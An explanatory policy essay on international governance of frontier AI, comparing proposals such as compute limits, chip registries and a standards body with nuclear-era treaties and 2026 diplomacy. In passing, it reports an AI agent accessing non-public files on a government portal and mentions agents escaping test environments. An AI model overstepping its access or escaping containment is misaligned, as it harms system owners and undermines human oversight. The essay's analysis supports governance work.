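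### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The committee thought inspections alone would fail, because a national uranium plant looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs. The authority would therefore control the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself, while countries ran safer facilities under licence. Any national enrichment plant would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to determine its purpose.

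Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

The Soviet Union replied five days later by proposing the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. Under Baruch's terms, it would have opened its mines and factories to an authority in which countries friendly to the United States had a majority, while the Americans still had their bombs. If the scheme had collapsed halfway, only the United States would have known how to make more bombs. In December a UN commission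 approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

Zaidi and Dafoe regard the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which leaders seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive. According to Hatz, they blame the Baruch Plan's failure on the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. In a RAND study that Hatz also reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) emphasize the plan's terms, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to take the same view of any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead.

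Fairer terms would probably not have been enough. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he was unlikely to stop it for any offer. But a successful plan still has to meet the condition identified in the RAND argument, that neither side exposes itself while the other keeps its advantage.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible

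Ireland first proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature ten years later. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from everyone else. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments, and China's first test in 1964 showed that the number of nuclear states was still growing. The Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb. Negotiations moved faster after the United States dropped plans for a NATO nuclear fleet that would have given West Germany a share in running it.

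The NPT also required much less of its main drafters, the United States and the Soviet Union, than the Baruch Plan had. Both kept their weapons, and most of the restrictions fell on other countries. China and France did not join until 1992, which suggests that an agreement can be useful before every major power has joined.

A similar bargain for AI would let the United States and China keep their frontier models while working together to prevent criminals and other states from getting the most dangerous abilities. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad agreement is likely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" means and see a benefit in collective restraint. A ban on spreading dangerous abilities would also disrupt the business of Chinese companies more than that of American companies that keep their weights private, because Chinese companies release many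 of the best open-weight models.

Mutual vulnerability may have made the nuclear agreements possible, but it has not prevented their decline. They also need governments' continued support. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, although inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The NPT review conference then failed in May 2026.

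### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield would build up a system for AI in stages, using access to advanced chips as the main reward for taking part:

1. **National regulation.** Companies would tell their government before a frontier training run. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, or even wait for approval, as they do for a rocket launch.
2. **An International AI Agency.** Like the IAEA, it would promote the technology as well as check compliance. It would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, starting with tests of models and eventually trying out inspections of data centres.
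3. **The Secure Chips Agreement.** This deal to sell advanced chips only to compliant countries would begin with a registry with a unique number for each chip, followed by random audits.
4. **A partnership between the United States, its allies and companies.** It would begin with a pilot project and gradually take over frontier training, at shared and heavily protected sites.

Belfield's plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing more computing power. He projects that the largest training run in 2030 could use about 2×10²⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, which would be very hard to hide. He concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, or if developers could spread training over many small sites. He also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

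The partnership is the closest of these ideas to international ownership. Belfield thinks it could be more legitimate and peaceful than a race between companies or single nations. But it has the same weakness as the Baruch Plan. Agreements with adversaries come only in its last phase, after the allies have merged their projects, so China would have good reason to see it as an attempt to make its disadvantage permanent.

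### A treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop dangerous AI development, possibly for decades. The two countries would form the initial executive council. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

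These limits are very low. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. On the same assumptions:

- a run at the ban's threshold, 10²⁴, would take about 320 chips
- a run at the monitoring threshold, 10²², would take about three

Inspectors could not find three chips by looking for unusually large data centres. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that intelligence agencies and police track down existing chips, move them into monitored facilities, and follow every new chip from the factory. States that did not join the coalition would face export controls and sanctions, and its members would disrupt forbidden projects if necessary.

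The draft also bans research that would advance superintelligence or make the limits harder to check. The older treaties offer little precedent for this. The NPT does not ban studying nuclear physics, and the BWC bans developing biological weapons without mentioning research. A ban on research would have to define which ideas are dangerous, and officials would enforce it partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

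Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would forgo some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and authoritarian governments might misuse the controls. They accept these drawbacks because nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, and they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

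Because both leading countries would stop, this plan treats China more fairly than Belfield's partnership does and requires more of Washington. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist, and offer a staged version and a full draft text for when it might.

### Trager's standards body

Trager (2026) proposes an arrangement that governments could set up within months, without a treaty or international inspectors. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

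FATF members assess whether each other's laws and regulators work, rather than inspecting banks. Countries that fall short may go on a "grey list", which can deter investment and make banking more expensive, according to RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026). Countries on the FATF's blacklist largely lose access to the international financial system.

An AI body would similarly certify governments rather than companies. Its standards might prohibit models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluation, and allow AI systems to develop their successors only under close supervision. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. For example, the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines and South Korea memory chips. Trager thinks China and the United States would probably join if their trading partners did. The body could also update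 its rules quickly, as the FATF did within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

Trager's own example shows that the start would be awkward. He suggests that officials could read American laws and executive orders to see whether companies must report AI incidents. At the end of 2026, they would find that a few US states require this but that no general federal rule does. Members would then have to decide whether to penalise the country that supplies most of their frontier models. The FATF has been cautious with powerful countries. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but rejected Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

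Scher and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that a standards body knows no better than anyone else how to align a superintelligent system with human values. If they are right, a certified country could still build something catastrophic. But standards could reduce nearer-term dangers, such as models escaping badly secured tests, and Trager presents the body he proposes as a foundation for further measures.

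### Several institutions instead of one

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that several institutions with different members, rather than a single body, will govern AI. Different institutions would assess the science, set standards, share benefits and deal with security threats. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) adds that countries can use different rules if they achieve equivalent results. On this view, a country or a group such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) can gain influence by hosting talks, even if it builds no frontier models.

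The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out a November 2026 agreement between Britain and Norway to explore sharing methods for testing models and knowledge of their risks. The statement creates no legal obligations, which is partly why two ministers could sign it alongside a conference.

Global health governance is roughly divided among separate bodies and agreements. The WHO handles outbreaks, the BWC bans biological weapons, and CEPI pays for vaccines. If one is stuck, the others can carry on, but nobody has to fill the gaps between them. A collection of voluntary arrangements is also unlikely to stop a company or government that is determined to go ahead, so this design suits warnings and standards much better than limits.

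### What leaders, scientists and companies asked for in 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, want mandatory testing before release, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also urge UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

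Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to A News. Its power to convene states is closer to the WHO director-general's power under the health regulations to call an emergency committee of experts when an outbreak may threaten other countries. That system starts with a government's duty to notify the WHO. The leaders called for shared reports of incidents, but not for a duty to tell the new institution that a model has crossed a threshold.

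The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories, according to Hindustan Times. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises an essay by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, reports that more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by late October. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept testing and independent audits. This would give the signatories some influence over developers based elsewhere.

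Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the leaders are wrong to focus on a global agreement, which would take years, when the EU and the United States could already use existing laws, including those against hacking, to punish companies and their executives. This is a good reason to enforce those laws now, but they do little for a country with no power over the company concerned.

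About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower proposal on 13 October, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They want an international body to set standards for containing models with strong cyber abilities and to keep a register of serious security incidents. Developers would at first have to keep such models physically disconnected from outside networks. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

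The companies have asked for international action too. In June OpenAI called for an organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Anthropic had written a week earlier that slowing global development would probably be good if it were possible. In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked Washington to support international work on tools for pacing development, and both companies endorsed the message. The employees did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). These appeals require little of the companies as long as no such organisation exists, but they would make it harder for the companies to oppose one later.

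### The United Nations, Washington and Beijing

The UN has two bodies devoted to AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who began a three-year term in February 2026 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to talk and next meets in May 2027. Neither body can inspect companies or give them orders. China has set up a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, which had 29 signatory countries at its launch in July.

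On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. China called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews, and its ambassador accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly. China's position is easier for a country that is behind to hold, because limits on frontier AI would slow the leader more.

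In November, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, TASS reports. The United States, the EU and Britain objected, as did Norway, which had helped launch the leaders' call two months earlier. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The dispute extended beyond AI, so the vote is a poor guide to which countries want international rules for it.

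The two leading powers, the United States and China, have made more progress with each other. On 20 September, senior American and Chinese officials promised further talks on AI safety, The Straits Times reports. After Presidents Trump and Xi met later that week, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

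An incident channel could be valuable even if the talks produce nothing else. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on a government health statistics portal. A review found that the agent had reached no sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026). If an American agent got into a Chinese ministry's files, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick message through the channel could correct the mistake.

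The Cold War is an encouraging precedent for crisis communication between rival states. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, eight months after agreeing to end the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about any nuclear accident that could be mistaken for an attack. But such channels work only if both sides are willing to use them. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

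### Rivalry

Chatham House argues that neither leading power would now accept an enforceable agreement, because the United States sees no reason to let other countries restrain its companies and China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential weights and training methods. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not verify Beijing's compliance.

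AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) replies that the obstacle is a lack of political will, not of monitoring technology. The two are hard to separate, because leaders are more likely to risk an agreement if they could easily detect cheating. Methods for checking large training runs are more developed than those for checking copied weights or small runs, so the claim is more convincing for a limit on the largest data centres than for the thresholds in Scher and colleagues' draft.

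States that cannot agree on inspections can still agree to limit activities they can monitor from abroad. By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had argued for years about banning all nuclear tests. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year to check for underground explosions, and the Soviet Union would accept only three. They therefore banned only tests in the air, under water and in space, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and both kept testing underground for decades. For AI, rivals could similarly start with limits on data centres that satellites can see, and postpone anything that requires access to a model's weights.

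Rivals can also cooperate on safety without agreeing to any limits. A study by Ding (2024), which Hatz reviews, examines American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and finds that sharing complex safety technology requires much more trust than sharing simple technology, because each side risks revealing sensitive information. This suggests that American and Chinese laboratories could exchange simple lessons, such as how an agent escaped a test environment, long before they could share the tools that keep a frontier model under control.

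### Private ownership

Frontier models belong to companies rather than to the states that sign treaties. Nuclear governance has largely solved the legal side of this problem. Private companies run Japan's nuclear power stations, for example, and IAEA inspectors visit them because Japan accepted inspections and wrote that duty into national law. Trager's standards body would work the same way, with each government regulating its own companies.

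The political side is harder, because neither the nuclear nor the biological record offers a good example of governments placing an industry as rich and important as AI under international limits. The US government allowed private companies into the nuclear industry only from 1954, under licence, whereas the AI industry became hugely valuable before most of the rules existed. Tech Policy Press complains that American AI governance now rests on executive power and on blueprints written by the companies' chief executives.

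### Disagreement about the danger

Some governments mainly fear cyberattacks, some fear dependence on foreign technology, and some researchers fear extinction. The scientific panel may narrow these differences. It has called the attack on Hugging Face one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of a path to losing control of AI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has encouraged the companies' experts to work with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

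Joint scientific work has helped states negotiate before. In 1958, experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva for seven weeks and agreed on the outline of a system for detecting nuclear tests. New American data soon reopened the argument about underground explosions, but the experts had given diplomats a common technical language for the negotiations that followed.

States can also agree on a measure without agreeing on why they want it. Many Western officials accepted the BWC because they thought biological weapons had little military value, others because they found the weapons abhorrent. Rules for containing AI agents during tests could likewise attract support for different reasons. A government that considers extinction from AI far-fetched may still want to keep another country's test agents out of its health records.

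### Slow negotiations

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). With less than a month left, governments have not reached one.

Slow negotiations are especially harmful in AI. In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, models at the end of a two-year negotiation would be able to complete tasks about 34 times as long as at the start (2^(24/4.7)), and any list of dangerous abilities in the first draft would be badly out of date.

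A treaty can avoid this by leaving the details to a technical body. The 8 kg figure for plutonium comes from the IAEA rather than the NPT, so the agency can change it without asking 191 governments to ratify a new treaty. Scher and colleagues would similarly let the parties adjust compute thresholds after their proposed agreement took effect.

Governments have sometimes acted very quickly. They opened the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents for signature five months after Chernobyl, and it took effect a month later. The final talks on the 1963 test ban lasted less than two weeks. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later. These cuts needed no treaty, but neither side gained the right to verify the other's.

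Preparation made much of this speed possible. IAEA experts had written guidelines on reporting accidents the year before Chernobyl, and diplomats had been discussing test bans since the 1950s. Governments could prepare similarly for AI by agreeing now on what a warning should contain, who should receive it, and which tests and inspections they would accept. A serious accident might then lead to an agreement within months, provided the leading powers wanted one.
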